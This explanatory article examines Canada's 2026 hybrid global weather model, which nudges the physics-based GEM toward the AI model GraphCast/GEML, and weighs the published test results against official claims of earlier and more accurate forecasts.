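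Wind and temperature were the obvious variables to nudge. (Strictly, GEM uses virtual temperature, which is adjusted slightly because moist air is lighter than dry air.) Humidity was harder to decide on. Nudging it reduced GEM's average errors in temperature and humidity near the ground, but worsened its forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity. It also added computing time, because the time spent on nudging grows in proportion to the number of variables.

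The research version had a further problem with humidity. GraphCast had been trained on European data, which differ systematically from ECCC's analyses in how much moisture the air holds. Nudging humidity would have pulled GEM toward the European average as well as toward a better forecast. GEML's later training on Canadian analyses should have reduced that difference, but humidity nudging is still off in the standard settings that Separovic and colleagues listed in April 2026.

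### Which heights

The nudging is at full strength between the 700 and 400 hPa pressure levels, about 3 to 7 km up. It fades to zero at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km) below that layer and at 250 hPa (about 10 km) above it. Because GEM's levels follow the terrain, the lower limit rises over mountains.

The upper limit reflects GraphCast's weakness in the stratosphere. Its training probably contributes to that weakness, since the training score weights errors at each level by air pressure. An error at 100 hPa counts about a tenth as much as the same error near the ground, so more accurate forecasts at the upper levels improve the score only slightly.

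Nudging stops above the layer where the weather that people notice happens, although an earlier ECCC study of regional modelling found that nudging near the ground could improve forecasts there considerably. That requires an accurate reference, and GraphCast has only three levels at or below 850 hPa. Over high ground, some of these levels lie underground, and *GEML 1.0* describes their values there as extrapolations. GraphCast was also trained on ERA5, whose mountains and surface conditions differ from GEM's. GEM's formulas for clouds and turbulence are sensitive to moisture in the lowest layer, so a reference with a different average moisture could make them give poor results.

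The hybrid improves on the old GDPS's forecasts near the ground only to the extent that better forecasts of winds and temperatures higher in the atmosphere improve the forecasts there.

### Which scales

The filter has two cut-offs. In the research version it kept waves longer than 2,750 km in full, removed waves shorter than 2,250 km, and kept part of those in between. For a wavelength λ between the two, the fraction kept is

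cos² [ (π/2) × (2,750/λ − 1) / (2,750/2,250 − 1) ].

At 2,500 km this gives 58%. A sharp cut-off would be simpler but would create false ripples in the map. The April 2026 settings move the lower cut-off slightly, to 2,200 km.

These numbers make the filter look more precise than it is. GEM covers the globe with two overlapping grids, shaped roughly like the two pieces of leather on a baseball, and the filter works on each grid separately. Over the whole globe, its effect fades gradually between wavelengths of 5,500 km and 2,000 km, so a 4,000 km wave is only partly nudged. A filter designed for a sphere would be more precise, but the program would have to transfer its fields back and forth between the two grids and a single global one, which is slow. Husain and colleagues accepted the rougher filter for what they described as a proof of concept.

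The scientists chose the cut-offs to match the smallest patterns that GraphCast shows at nearly full strength after day three. GraphCast resolves finer patterns on the first day, so a filter that started fine and became coarser might have used more of its information. The scientists tried varying the cut-offs with lead time and found negligible improvement.

With fixed cut-offs, the hybrid's patterns between 2,000 and 4,000 km are about 10% too weak near day ten, because GraphCast's are too weak at the lower end of that range. The scientists also tried a version that followed GraphCast's resolution more strictly. It avoided this weakening, but it nudged fewer patterns and lost a significant part of the gain in accuracy. They therefore kept the fixed cut-offs and accepted slight blurring at the end of the forecast.

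This choice also limits the benefit in the first three days of the forecast. Husain and colleagues say the patterns that matter most for short-range accuracy are smaller than those the filter lets through. Nudging them would help early on but weaken them later, because GraphCast blurs them. The operational settings therefore favour days four to ten, and ECCC is testing a separate version for shorter forecasts.

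### How strongly

The relaxation time is arguably the most important setting, according to Husain and colleagues. They found problems at both ends of the range.

Six hours is the natural lower limit for the relaxation time because GraphCast's outputs are six hours apart. With a shorter time, GEM would closely follow the straight-line estimates between outputs, in which waves are weakened. Even at six hours, the nudging turned out to be too strong. The nudged fields developed errors over mountains, where the two models have different terrain, and interpolation between vertical levels added more errors.

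Forecasts began to blur when the nudging timescale exceeded 24 hours, and the blurring was worst at 48 hours. It appeared around the cut-off scales at day three or four of the forecast and had spread to all scales by day ten. With weak nudging, the two models' large-scale patterns have time to drift apart before the nudging averages them. Even weaker nudging would leave GEM nearly unconstrained, reducing both the averaging and the benefit of nudging.

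The scientists chose a relaxation time of 12 hours. A small averaging effect remains at that setting, which they acknowledge may account for part of the hybrid's measured advantage over GraphCast in the middle atmosphere. They also kept the relaxation time constant through all ten days. GraphCast's errors grow with lead time, but its largest patterns stay better placed than GEM's throughout, so GEM would not do better without GraphCast's guidance at any point in the forecast.

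Separovic and colleagues list the operational variables, heights and scales but not the relaxation time. The 12-hour figure comes from the research version.

### What it costs to run

Nudging made the research version take about 25% longer to run than GEM alone on the same processors. Nearly all of the extra time goes to the filter and to reading and interpolating the reference fields, which GEM does at every step. Running GraphCast adds very little.

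The extra computation is modest by the standards of weather forecasting. When the GDPS moved to a 15 km grid in 2019, the number of air columns grew by a factor of about 2.8, and any shortening of the time step would have added more computation.

The 25% figure is for unoptimized code. Husain and colleagues suggested speeding up the filter and having a separate process read the reference data while GEM computes. They also proposed nudging only at steps close to GraphCast's six-hourly outputs, which would reduce computation and avoid most of the straight-line estimates. ECCC hasn't published an equivalent figure for the operational version, but it may well be lower.

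### How ECCC trained GEML

ECCC's scientists trained GEML "from scratch", according to *GEML 1.0*, rather than using Google DeepMind's weights as the research version did. They used training code from their other research projects. The trained model runs in DeepMind's published GraphCast program without any changes.

The training closely followed DeepMind's recipe. In the main stage, which used ERA5 data, the network trained on each starting date about 184 times. The adjustments to its weights grew briefly at the start, then shrank more than three-thousandfold. Later stages used the smallest adjustments, so they refined what the network had learned without overwriting it.

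Descriptions of the last stages of training differ. According to the Meteorological Service of Canada's *Experimental Global Environmental eMuLator (GDPS-GEML) data in GRIB2 format*, ECCC refined the experimental version of GEML on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2021. The slides by Separovic and colleagues describe a newer GEML, due to become operational in May 2026. Its training used ECMWF analyses for only 2016 to 2018, then ECCC's own analyses for 2019 to 2023.

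A notice to data users supports the slides. In April 2026 the Meteorological Service of Canada suspended distribution of the experimental GEML data because it had updated the model with "weights retrained using our own analyses". It expected the update to further improve the hybrid's medium- and long-range forecasts but gave no figures.

The operational GEML almost certainly learned from Canadian analyses as well as European ones. The main evidence against this is *Global Environmental eMuLator*, the official data record from Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC). ECCC updated it on 27 May 2026, the day after the switch, and it still gives the older training data. But its description repeats the experimental version's almost word for word, so ECCC probably carried the text over without revising that part. The slides and the notice are more specific than the record, and they agree with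 each other.

The Canadian data begin in 2019 because ECCC has no consistent series of analyses from before then. In July of that year, ECCC introduced the finer grid and increased the number of vertical levels from 80 to 84. Training on these analyses began with 1,000 batches of single six-hour forecasts, to keep the network stable while it adapted to a new centre's data. Another 5,000 batches of three-day forecasts followed. Together, these make up about 2% of all the batches in GEML's training, but about 12% of the training when counted in six-hour steps.

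There was already evidence that brief retraining could help. In *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (Subich, 2024), an ECCC scientist further trained the version of GraphCast with 37 vertical levels on Canadian analyses from July 2019 to December 2021. The retraining took 37 GPU-days, equivalent to about nine days on four graphics processors. The retrained model significantly outperformed both the original GraphCast and ECCC's operational forecast, with useful accuracy in the lower atmosphere from day one to day ten.

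Training on Canadian analyses should especially help the hybrid. GEML starts each forecast from a Canadian analysis, and a network trained only on European analyses may first shift the forecast toward the European average. Nudging would then pass that shift on to GEM. However, ECCC's analyses contain some of GEM's systematic errors, so GEML may have learned some of them too. Because GEML was trained on ECCC's analyses, comparing its forecasts with them now favours it, and weather balloon observations provide a fairer test.

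### Licences

Licensing may also explain why ECCC trained its own model. The retrained weights from Subich's study, published as *graphcast_finetune_2019_2021*, carry a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to keep the same terms. They presumably inherited this restriction from DeepMind's weights, which were their starting point. A ban on commercial use would be awkward for a national weather service, whose data go to airlines, farms, energy companies and private forecasters.

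GEML 1.0 contains none of DeepMind's weights. ECCC released it under Canada's Open Government Licence, which allows commercial use and adaptation as long as users credit the source. Other centres can therefore build on the Canadian weights without the licence restriction on DeepMind's. *GEML 1.0* doesn't give licensing as the reason for not using DeepMind's weights, and ECCC may also have wanted control over future retraining.

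Others can also examine the rest of the method, because GEM is free software and the scientists published the additional nudging code and their chosen settings alongside *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*. Another weather service could connect a different AI model to a different physics-based model in the same way if the physics-based model supports spectral nudging.

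## Retrospective forecasts: how much accuracy improved

ECCC's scientists first tested the hybrid on weather that had already happened. For a retrospective forecast, they start the model from a past analysis, give it no later information, and compare its output with the weather that followed. This lets them test a whole season without waiting for it and run the old model from the same starting points.

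In these tests, the hybrid beat the old GDPS for nearly every variable, height and region. Its advantage in forecasting the Northern Hemisphere's large weather patterns a week ahead was 8 to 11 hours, less than the full day the government has promised.

### The 2022 experiment

*Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* gives the fullest account of the testing. The scientists started a ten-day forecast every 36 hours, alternating between midnight and noon UTC, from 1 December 2021 to 27 February 2022 (60 forecasts) and from 1 June to 31 August 2022 (62 forecasts). For each starting time they ran the old GDPS, the hybrid and GraphCast alone, all from the same ECCC analysis. This makes small differences between the models easier to detect, because a week that was hard to forecast was hard for all three.

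The test compared the hybrid with the version of the GDPS that ECCC introduced in June 2024. Over the following year, ECCC changed only that version's use of observations and the statistical correction of its output, according to the Meteorological Service of Canada's chronology. The hybrid's gains are therefore over a model close to the one it replaced in 2026, rather than an outdated one.

The forecasts overlap, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of forecasts. A new ten-day forecast began every 36 hours, so a typical day in January fell within six or seven of them, and one long-lasting high-pressure system could affect many of the results. The scientists marked most differences as significant at the 90% level, which is fairly lenient, and with so many comparisons some would appear significant by chance. But chance would produce about as many losses as gains, and the hybrid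 had very few losses.

### Checking against independent data

Scoring forecasts against ECCC's own analysis for the day they predicted can give GEM an unfair advantage, because ECCC makes the analysis partly from short GEM forecasts. If GEM runs 1 °C too warm over a stretch of ocean where nobody takes measurements, the analysis will be too warm there as well. GEM's forecast will then look accurate, and a hybrid that removed the excess warmth would get a worse score despite being closer to the true temperature.

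The scientists therefore relied mainly on other data, including readings from weather balloons, which measure temperature, humidity and wind directly as they rise. ECCC uses balloon data in its analyses, but a balloon launched on Saturday can't have influenced a forecast that started the Monday before. Nearly all balloons are launched from land, so they provide little data on the Pacific, where much of Canada's weather comes from.

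ECMWF's analyses cover the whole globe and don't depend on GEM, but comparing forecasts with them could make the hybrid look more accurate than it is. Google DeepMind used ECMWF analyses in the final stage of GraphCast's training, so GraphCast may have learned some of their systematic errors, and nudging would pass those on to the hybrid. The scientists got very similar results from the balloons and from the ECMWF analyses, which suggests that shared errors had little effect.

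For conditions near the ground, the evaluation used weather stations around the world, including an extra set of Canadian observations. It excluded stations whose altitude differed by more than 100 metres from the model's terrain, as well as measured winds below 1.5 metres per second. The altitude rule is sensible because a 15 km grid can't represent a narrow valley. But it probably excludes many mountain towns, which makes the results less informative for places like Banff than for places like Winnipeg.

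### Results above the ground

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and it has the same units as the quantity being forecast. For each variable, height and lead time, the scientists calculated

improvement = 100% × [RMSE(old GDPS) / RMSE(hybrid) − 1].

A positive number means the hybrid was more accurate. (An improvement of 10% on this scale corresponds to an error about 9% smaller.)

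The hybrid's forecasts were closer to weather balloon measurements than the existing model's for nearly all variables, lead times and heights, in both seasons. Its RMSE was 5 to 10% lower for the 500 hPa height, which is the altitude, about 5.5 km, where air pressure falls to 500 hPa. Meteorologists use this height as a standard benchmark because a map of it shows the troughs and ridges that steer surface weather.

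Nudging GEM only between about 1.5 and 10 km improved its forecasts by about the same amount at all heights. GraphCast's weakness at high altitudes did not carry over to the hybrid.

Blurring doesn't explain the hybrid's improvement. Filtering out small patterns had removed much of GraphCast's advantage over the old GDPS, but it barely changed the hybrid's. The hybrid also kept nearly the full strength of GEM's patterns at almost all scales and lead times.

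If the percentage improvement is the same whether or not small patterns are included, the hybrid must also be predicting those better, by roughly the same fraction as the large ones. The nudging directly adjusts only the large patterns, but the small ones develop around them.

The hybrid and GraphCast were closer in accuracy. With small patterns removed from both forecasts, the hybrid was more accurate in the middle and upper atmosphere, except for humidity. GraphCast was more accurate in the lowest layer, except for the height of the pressure surfaces. Both exceptions and GraphCast's advantage in the lowest layer are consistent with the hybrid's design, which doesn't nudge humidity or anything near the ground.

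The hybrid also had a small but growing lead over GraphCast in mid-level temperature and west-to-east wind, two of the variables it nudges toward GraphCast. This was less expected, because a model pulled toward a reference should end up somewhere between the reference and its own forecast. The scientists suggest that GEM's realistic small patterns may feed back on the large ones and improve them. A more ordinary effect, the averaging of the two models, could also explain the lead, and the scientists didn't run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

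### Seasons and regions

Accuracy improved about half as much in summer as in winter. GraphCast's lead over the GDPS in large-scale temperature and west-to-east wind was also about half as big in summer, so making GEM follow GraphCast had less potential to improve the forecasts.

The scientists scored the Northern Hemisphere, the Southern Hemisphere, the tropics, North America, Europe and Asia separately. The hybrid had lower errors than the old GDPS in every region except Asia, where it did worse in the middle and upper atmosphere in summer. The Asian region runs from 25° to 60° north and from roughly Pakistan to Japan.

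GraphCast also predicted large patterns less accurately than GEM at middle levels over Asia that summer. The hybrid can't detect this while it runs. It nudges GEM toward the AI forecast with the same strength everywhere, so the nudging makes GEM worse where the AI forecast is worse. A future version could nudge GEM less where the AI model has a poor record, but one bad summer isn't much evidence for choosing those places.

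The hybrid did better in both seasons over the North American region, the most relevant one for Canadian readers. That region extends from northern Mexico to the high Arctic, so its scores also include most of the United States. The scientists didn't give separate figures for Canada.

In the 2022 retrospective forecasts, GraphCast improved GEM's predictions five to seven days ahead, even though it had learned from weather only up to 2021 at the latest. This bears on an objection from Cindy Day, a Halifax meteorologist with more than 40 years of experience. According to Insurance Business, Day told CBC News that with the climate changing so quickly, analysing so much old data might not make a big difference to forecasts at that range. Her objection could be stronger for record-breaking heat or for a model that goes many years without retraining, and average scores from a single year can't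 rule that out.

### Near the ground

The hybrid's gains were notably smaller near the ground, where people experience the weather, than higher up. When checked against surface station observations, its forecasts of pressure, temperature, humidity and wind were still generally better than the old GDPS's in all regions. These surface gains were even smaller in summer, and the tropics had the smallest gains of any region.

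Surface pressure improved the most, because the nudged winds redistribute the air above. Temperature near the ground improved less, because it depends partly on soil moisture, snow cover, low cloud and terrain, none of which the nudging adjusts.

The newer version of GEML seems to have made little difference to this. At a workshop that began four days after the government's announcement, Separovic and colleagues listed "relatively small improvements in near-surface meteorology at all lead times" as one of two limitations of ECCC's current hybrids.

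### The first three days

The other limitation they listed was "negligible improvements at short lead times", meaning the first 72 hours, compared with the medium range. In the 2022 balloon comparison, the improvement started small and grew gradually over those 72 hours, as the theory predicts.

Other ECCC staff have described the gains in similar terms. Just before the switch, the Meteorological Service of Canada told data users that the new version was more accurate "especially beyond day 3". Corbeil and colleagues wrote in their slides that the improvement came "after day 4". Jean-François Caron, a scientist who helped develop the hybrid, told reporters that the public would see big gains from day 3 to day 7.

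The 2022 test slightly supports the government's promise of better short-term forecasts, because the differences early in the forecast period mostly favoured the hybrid. But they were too small to help someone decide whether to cancel tomorrow's outdoor event.

### From scores to hours

A 5 to 10% smaller error is hard to picture, which is why forecasters like to express progress as extra hours. The hours in the 2022 study come from a different score, the anomaly correlation. At each point, the scientists subtract the normal value for the time of year from both the forecast and the analysis, then correlate what is left:

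ACC = Σ f′a′ / √(Σ f′² × Σ a′²)

Here f′ is the forecast's departure from normal, a′ is the analysis's departure, and the sums cover all points in the region. The score is 1 when the departures match in position and relative size, and 0 when they are unrelated. Without subtracting the normal values, any forecast with warm tropics and cold poles would score well. Multiplying all the forecast's departures by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so making every pattern weaker doesn't raise it.

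The scientists calculated the improvement in hours by finding the lead time at which the old GDPS had the same score as the hybrid at day seven, using ECMWF's analyses as the truth.

| Quantity and region | December–February | June–August |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, Northern Hemisphere | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| 500 hPa height, Southern Hemisphere | 13 hours | 3 hours |
| West-to-east wind about 1.5 km up, tropics | 24 hours or more | 24 hours or more |

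So in the northern winter, the hybrid's seven-day forecast was about as accurate as the old system's forecast at six days and 13 hours.

These figures are not very stable. An earlier draft of the study gave 18 hours for the Northern Hemisphere in winter and more than 24 for the Southern Hemisphere in its summer, and the final version reduced them to 11 and 13. The hours are the horizontal distance between two score curves, and when the curves slope gently, a small change in either one can change that distance a lot. The percentages are probably a safer guide to how much better the hybrid is.

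The Southern Hemisphere gained 13 hours in summer and only 3 in winter, although the scientists write that nudging helps more in winter because large patterns then play a bigger part in regional weather. With one season of each kind, the difference could be chance.

### Does a six-day forecast match the old five-day one?

The government claims 24 extra hours at day six. ECCC and its staff have given several figures, which measure different things.

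| Source | Gain | Quantity | Region | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* | 8–11 hours | 500 hPa height | Northern Hemisphere | Day 7 |
| Husain and colleagues | 12–18 hours | "Overall", given alongside 500 hPa height | Not specified | Peak at day 7 |
| Meteorological Service of Canada | About 12 hours | Not specified | Not specified | Day 7 |
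| Husain's interview, CP24 | 12–24 hours | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada, April release | 24 hours | Not specified | Not specified | Day 6 |

Sources written for a broader audience report a larger improvement. The Meteorological Service of Canada, which writes for people who feed the forecasts into their own software, gave a figure of half a day and repeated it in a later notice that listed 20 May as the launch date. Caron has publicly endorsed the figure of a full day, so the larger number has support beyond the press office.

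The 12 to 18 hours come from a conference abstract of May 2025. By then the scientists were using ECCC's own trained version of GraphCast, and they again reported an RMSE 5 to 10% lower for the 500 hPa height. Those two ranges allow a rough check on what a full day would require. If the error grows by a factor g each day, and the new model's error is smaller by a fraction r, the gain is

hours gained = 24 × ln[1 / (1 − r)] / ln g.

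If a 5% reduction in error at day seven corresponds to a 12-hour gain and a 10% reduction to an 18-hour gain, then g is between about 1.11 and 1.15, meaning that the error grows by 11 to 15% a day. A 24-hour gain at day seven would then need a reduction of roughly 10 to 13%, at or above the top of the published range. Forecast errors usually grow faster in percentage terms at shorter lead times, so making a six-day forecast as accurate as the old five-day forecast should take an even larger reduction. The abstract's statement that the gain peaks at day seven is consistent with this.

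Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC) has usually published the evidence for a major upgrade. The Meteorological Service of Canada's chronology links to technical notes for the new GDPS versions of 2019, 2021 and 2024. A similar note for the hybrid would be the natural place to support the 24-hour figure, since neither the April release nor the launch backgrounder gives a variable, region or score for it. In the backgrounder, ECCC says it systematically compared the hybrid's forecasts with the old system's, but it doesn't give the results.

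The larger figure could still have a basis. Forecasts of tropical winds improved by a day or more in the 2022 test, though Canadians reading about "our six-day forecast" are unlikely to think of tropical winds. The operational GEML has also been trained further on Canadian analyses, and its gain may be larger than the research version's. Or someone may have rounded 18 hours up to a day.

On the published evidence, the hybrid predicts large weather patterns six days ahead about as accurately as the old model did five and a half days ahead. This is a big improvement for a single upgrade. ECCC's scientists haven't published a gain in hours for temperature and wind near the ground, but the smaller percentage improvements there suggest it would be less than half a day.

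The release also says the hybrid will predict major systems "from 8 to over 24 hours earlier", a range that resembles the 2022 results. The low end matches the Northern Hemisphere's summer gain in 500 hPa height, and the high end matches the gain in tropical winds (or, in the earlier draft, the Southern Hemisphere's summer gain). If the range came from those results, it describes average gains in predicting upper-air patterns around the world, and the gain at Canada's latitudes would be 8 to 11 hours.

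### What the 2022 test can't settle

The figures from the 2022 study are for a research version that used Google DeepMind's weights and ran GEM without its ocean model. The difference in weights matters more than the missing ocean model, because the whole gain comes from the AI model's large-scale patterns and the old GDPS also ran without the ocean model. The May 2025 results hint that ECCC's own weights do at least as well as DeepMind's, but the gains in hours may have been measured in different seasons or with different scores.

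Rerunning the 2022 forecasts with the operational GEML wouldn't solve the problem, because its training included ECCC's analyses from 2019 to 2023. Separovic and colleagues report that the last stage of training alone used 160,000 examples. Those five years contain about 7,300 starting times at six-hour intervals, so the network would have trained on each one about 20 times, including those in 2022. It can't have memorized all the analyses, since a single one contains more numbers than the network has weights, but it may have adjusted to peculiarities of those years. A test on 2022 would then overstate how well it predicts new weather.

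The training data for the experimental GEML that ECCC distributed in 2025 ended in 2021, according to the Meteorological Service of Canada, so results for 2022 would be a fair test of that version. But they wouldn't measure the effect of the later Canadian training.

The research version may have had a milder form of the same problem. DeepMind used ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021 for GraphCast's final training, and 21 of the 60 winter forecasts started in December 2021. If the training data ran to the end of that year, GraphCast had been trained on some of the weather it was predicting. The effect is probably small. The hybrid also did better in the summer forecasts, which have no such overlap, though by a smaller margin.

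A fair test of the operational system must use weather from 2024 or later. ECCC could check the six-day claim directly by comparing the hybrid's six-day forecasts and the old GDPS's five-day forecasts for the same dates against measurements from Canadian stations. It already has these forecasts because it ran the two systems side by side for more than a year before the launch.

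## Severe weather: extremes, rain, snow and storm tracks

A model's average error can shrink without its forecasts of storms and heat waves improving, because these events make up a small share of a season's weather. So ECCC's scientists looked separately at extremes, precipitation and tropical cyclones in the same 2022 forecasts. The hybrid beat the old GDPS on winter precipitation and cyclone tracks. On strong winds and high temperatures, it did much better than GraphCast but about the same as the old GDPS.

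### Strong winds and high temperatures

The scientists compared five-day forecasts with readings from weather stations across North America. They ranked the forecast and measured wind speeds separately, from lowest to highest, and compared values at the same rank. At the 99th percentile, for example, they compared the speed that 1% of the forecasts exceeded with the speed that 1% of the measurements exceeded.

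GraphCast's late-afternoon winds were too weak, and the error grew with wind speed. Near the 99th percentile, they were about 3 metres per second (11 km/h) too low, according to *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*. Its summer afternoon temperatures were 2 to 4 °C too low from the middle of the range upward, but its coldest winter morning temperatures had no noticeable error.

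Blurring can explain the weak winds, since averaging the possible outcomes removes the strongest ones. It doesn't fully explain the cold summer afternoons, because averaging should leave the middle of the temperature range roughly unchanged. The scientists suggest that differences between the land surface in ERA5 and in ECCC's analyses also contributed. The hybrid avoids both faults because GEM computes the winds and temperatures near the ground, where it isn't nudged.

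The old GDPS also used GEM near the ground, and the scientists found no significant difference between it and the hybrid. The government's statement that the hybrid predicts extremes "more accurately" is therefore true relative to GraphCast, but this test doesn't support it relative to the old GDPS. ECCC's scientists have usually made only the narrower comparison with AI models. Caron told reporters that AI models "lack the fine-scale details, like high wind gusts", according to Insurance Business.

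The test can't rule out an improvement over the old GDPS either, because sorting the values discards their dates and places. A model that predicted every gale a day late could still match the measurements perfectly. The sorted lists show whether a model produces enough strong winds and hot afternoons, and two models that share GEM's fine detail should be about equal on that. If better large-scale patterns help with extremes, the benefit should appear in the timing and location of the gales. To measure it, ECCC would have to count how many gales each system predicted at the right place and time, and how many of its predicted gales never occurred.

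### Rain and snow

The scientists did make such a count for precipitation. They took the fifth day of each forecast and checked, for a range of 24-hour amounts, whether the forecast and the measurement at each North American station exceeded that amount. If both did, the forecast was a hit (H). If only the measurement did, it was a miss (M), and if only the forecast did, it was a false alarm (F). One standard summary of these counts is the equitable threat score:

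ETS = (H − C) / (H + M + F − C)

C is the number of hits that random guessing would produce. The score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than guessing.

Suppose 1,000 station reports include 100 cases of heavy precipitation. A model predicts 110 cases, with 50 hits and 60 false alarms, and misses the other 50 cases that occurred. Predicting 110 cases at random would produce about 11 hits, so the model's score is (50 − 11)/(50 + 50 + 60 − 11) = 39/149, or 0.26. If a new model has the same 50 hits but only 45 false alarms, its score is 0.30.

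In winter, the hybrid's precipitation forecasts were significantly better than the old GDPS's, mainly because it made fewer false alarms. Someone planning a trip five days ahead would see fewer forecasts of snow that never arrives. The hybrid improved less at predicting the snowfalls that did occur. The scores combine rain and snow, so they don't show whether it is better at predicting which of the two will fall, or at predicting freezing rain.

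In summer the change was negligible. Summer rain often comes from showers that form when the large-scale winds are weak, so correcting those winds barely improves the forecast. The scientists think that nudging the lower atmosphere as well might help somewhat, by reducing GEM's systematic errors there.

### Hurricane tracks

Because large-scale winds steer tropical cyclones, nudging should improve forecasts of their tracks. The scientists compared the 62 summer forecasts with an international archive of observed tracks in the western Atlantic and the eastern and western Pacific. The hybrid placed the storms closer to their true positions than the old GDPS did.

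The old GDPS tended to move cyclones too slowly and too far to the right of their actual paths. The hybrid reduced the slow bias, especially after day five, and showed signs of reducing the rightward bias. Both errors matter in Atlantic Canada. For example, when a hurricane is moving north along the American coast, a rightward error can make the forecast keep it out at sea when it is actually heading for Nova Scotia.

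The hybrid made little difference to forecasts of cyclone strength. Like the old GDPS, it predicted maximum winds that were too weak, although both models produced stronger cyclones than GraphCast did. A cyclone's core is far smaller than the patterns the hybrid nudges, and GraphCast blurs the core, so the scientists expect better intensity forecasts to come mainly from improving GEM.

These results support the government's promise of more confidence in storm tracks, at least for tropical cyclones. But they come from one summer. The last forecast started on 31 August, so the test did not include Hurricane Fiona, which struck Atlantic Canada that September.

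### Storm Eunice

The most striking case in the 2022 forecasts is Eunice, a winter storm that hit Ireland, Britain and north-western Europe on 18 February. The scientists compared the three models' forecasts for 00:00 UTC that day, as the storm approached.

| Forecast started | Lead time | Old GDPS | GraphCast | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 UTC, 12 February | 5.5 days | No storm | No storm | Storm |
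| 00 UTC, 14 February | 4 days | Storm | Storm | Storm |

The scientists think GraphCast may have predicted large-scale winds that favoured a storm but blurred the smaller patterns needed for one to develop. The old GDPS could produce such patterns but had less accurate large-scale winds. The hybrid combined GraphCast's large-scale winds with GEM's fine detail, and the storm developed during the run.

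It is hard to measure how much earlier the hybrid predicted the storm than the old GDPS, because the test forecasts began 36 hours apart. In daily use the GDPS runs every 12 hours, so it would have run twice in between, at 00 and 12 UTC on 13 February, and the old GDPS might have predicted the storm in either run. If the hybrid first predicted the storm in the 12 February run, it was 12, 24 or 36 hours ahead.

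Eunice demonstrates that the hybrid can predict a major storm that both of its components miss, but not how often this happens. The scientists chose Eunice to illustrate the method, and a favourable example would be easy to find even if the hybrid were no better than the other two models. Suppose each of three equally good models has a 50% chance of catching any given storm at this lead time, independently of the others. The hybrid alone would then catch one storm in eight, or about three in a season with 24 storms. The old GDPS alone would catch three others. (Real models that start from the same analysis are less independent than this, so such cases would be rarer.)

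A fair test would choose storms by a rule set in advance, such as every low that deepens below a certain pressure. It would then record when each model began to predict each storm consistently, and count the storms each model predicted that never formed. ECCC has said it ran the hybrid on past storms, but it hasn't published results of this kind.

### Earlier predictions and earlier warnings

The evidence supports a more modest improvement than the 8 to 24 hours of extra blizzard warning that readers might infer from official statements. The April announcement promised predictions of major systems "8 to over 24 hours earlier", and the May backgrounder from Environment and Climate Change Canada promised Canadians "more time to prepare".

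The announcement attributes the hours to better "large-scale accuracy", so they are probably an average gain in predictability. At day seven that gain was 8 to 11 hours in the Northern Hemisphere, slightly less than the 12 hours between GDPS runs, so a meteorologist looking a week ahead should get forecasts of a given quality about one run earlier than before. For a particular storm, the new model could be earlier than the old one by a day or more, as it may have been with Eunice, or it could be no earlier, or even later.

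Public warnings will probably go out at about the same time as before, since they come long after a storm first appears in a model. Meteorologists concentrate on severe weather in the next two days, and at that range the hybrid is hardly more accurate than the old GDPS. The extra hours are more likely to help people who act on less certain information several days ahead, such as a power company arranging repair crews or a city deciding whether to bring in more snowploughs.

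Of the three kinds of weather the announcement named, the evidence is strongest for winter storms, where both the large-scale patterns and the precipitation forecasts improved. The method seems well suited to heat waves because the high-pressure systems that cause them are so large, but the hybrid's gains were generally smaller in summer than in winter, and the temperature comparison didn't test timing. For atmospheric rivers, the hybrid's better wind forecasts should help it place the band of moist air, but it doesn't nudge the moisture itself, and the 2022 study has no separate results for them.

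### Tornadoes, hail and local downpours

Much of Canada's most dangerous summer weather is too small for the hybrid to predict directly. Its grid points are 15 km apart, and it shows realistic variation only in patterns wider than about 90 to 120 km. A thunderstorm that drops hail on one suburb may be 10 km across, and a tornado is usually much less than a kilometre wide.

Averaging over a grid box also hides local downpours. Suppose 60 mm of rain, enough to flood basements, falls on an area 5 km by 5 km while the surrounding land stays dry. A 15 km by 15 km grid box containing that area is nine times as large, so its average rainfall is less than 7 mm. Even a perfect forecast of that average would indicate only an ordinary wet afternoon.

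The hybrid can still help indirectly by predicting a few days ahead that warm, moist air and strong upper winds will meet over southern Manitoba. These conditions favour severe thunderstorms but don't determine which town gets one. Forecasters then use finer regional models. ECCC is also working on AI guidance for models with kilometre-scale grids.

The official products for thunderstorms work at shorter range. The Thunderstorm Outlooks that Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced in June show where conditions may favour thunderstorms or tornadoes over the next 36 hours. To issue warnings, forecasters now draw a shape around the area at greatest risk and update it as the storm moves, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *New targeted warnings for severe thunderstorms and tornadoes* (2026). By then they are tracking an existing storm, largely with radar.

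Chris Scott, a meteorologist at the company that owns The Weather Network, is most excited about AI for nowcasting, which is forecasting for the next few minutes and hours (Scott, 2026, *AI is revolutionizing weather forecasting*). A global model that forecasts ten days ahead is a different tool. About two weeks after the hybrid's launch, a storm brought hail and tornadoes to southern Manitoba, and experts publicly voiced concern about ECCC's cuts to its radar research team (Karpa, 2026, *'It's a little troubling'*). Better forecasts of large-scale winds can't make up for weaker radar research when people have only minutes to take shelter.

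### Record-breaking weather

In its case for the hybrid, ECCC assumes that a physics-based model handles extremes better than an AI model. Four studies from 2026 tested this on weather that broke local records. They used ECMWF's physics-based model, which has a finer grid than the GDPS, and none included GEM or the hybrid.

The strongest support for the assumption comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds at each place in each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Then they looked at cases in 2020 that broke those records, including more than 160,000 for heat. (One heat wave can account for thousands, since each grid point and time counts separately.)

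Most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than ECMWF's model over all the weather of 2020. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, ECMWF's model was more accurate than GraphCast and two other AI models at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond the weather they trained on.

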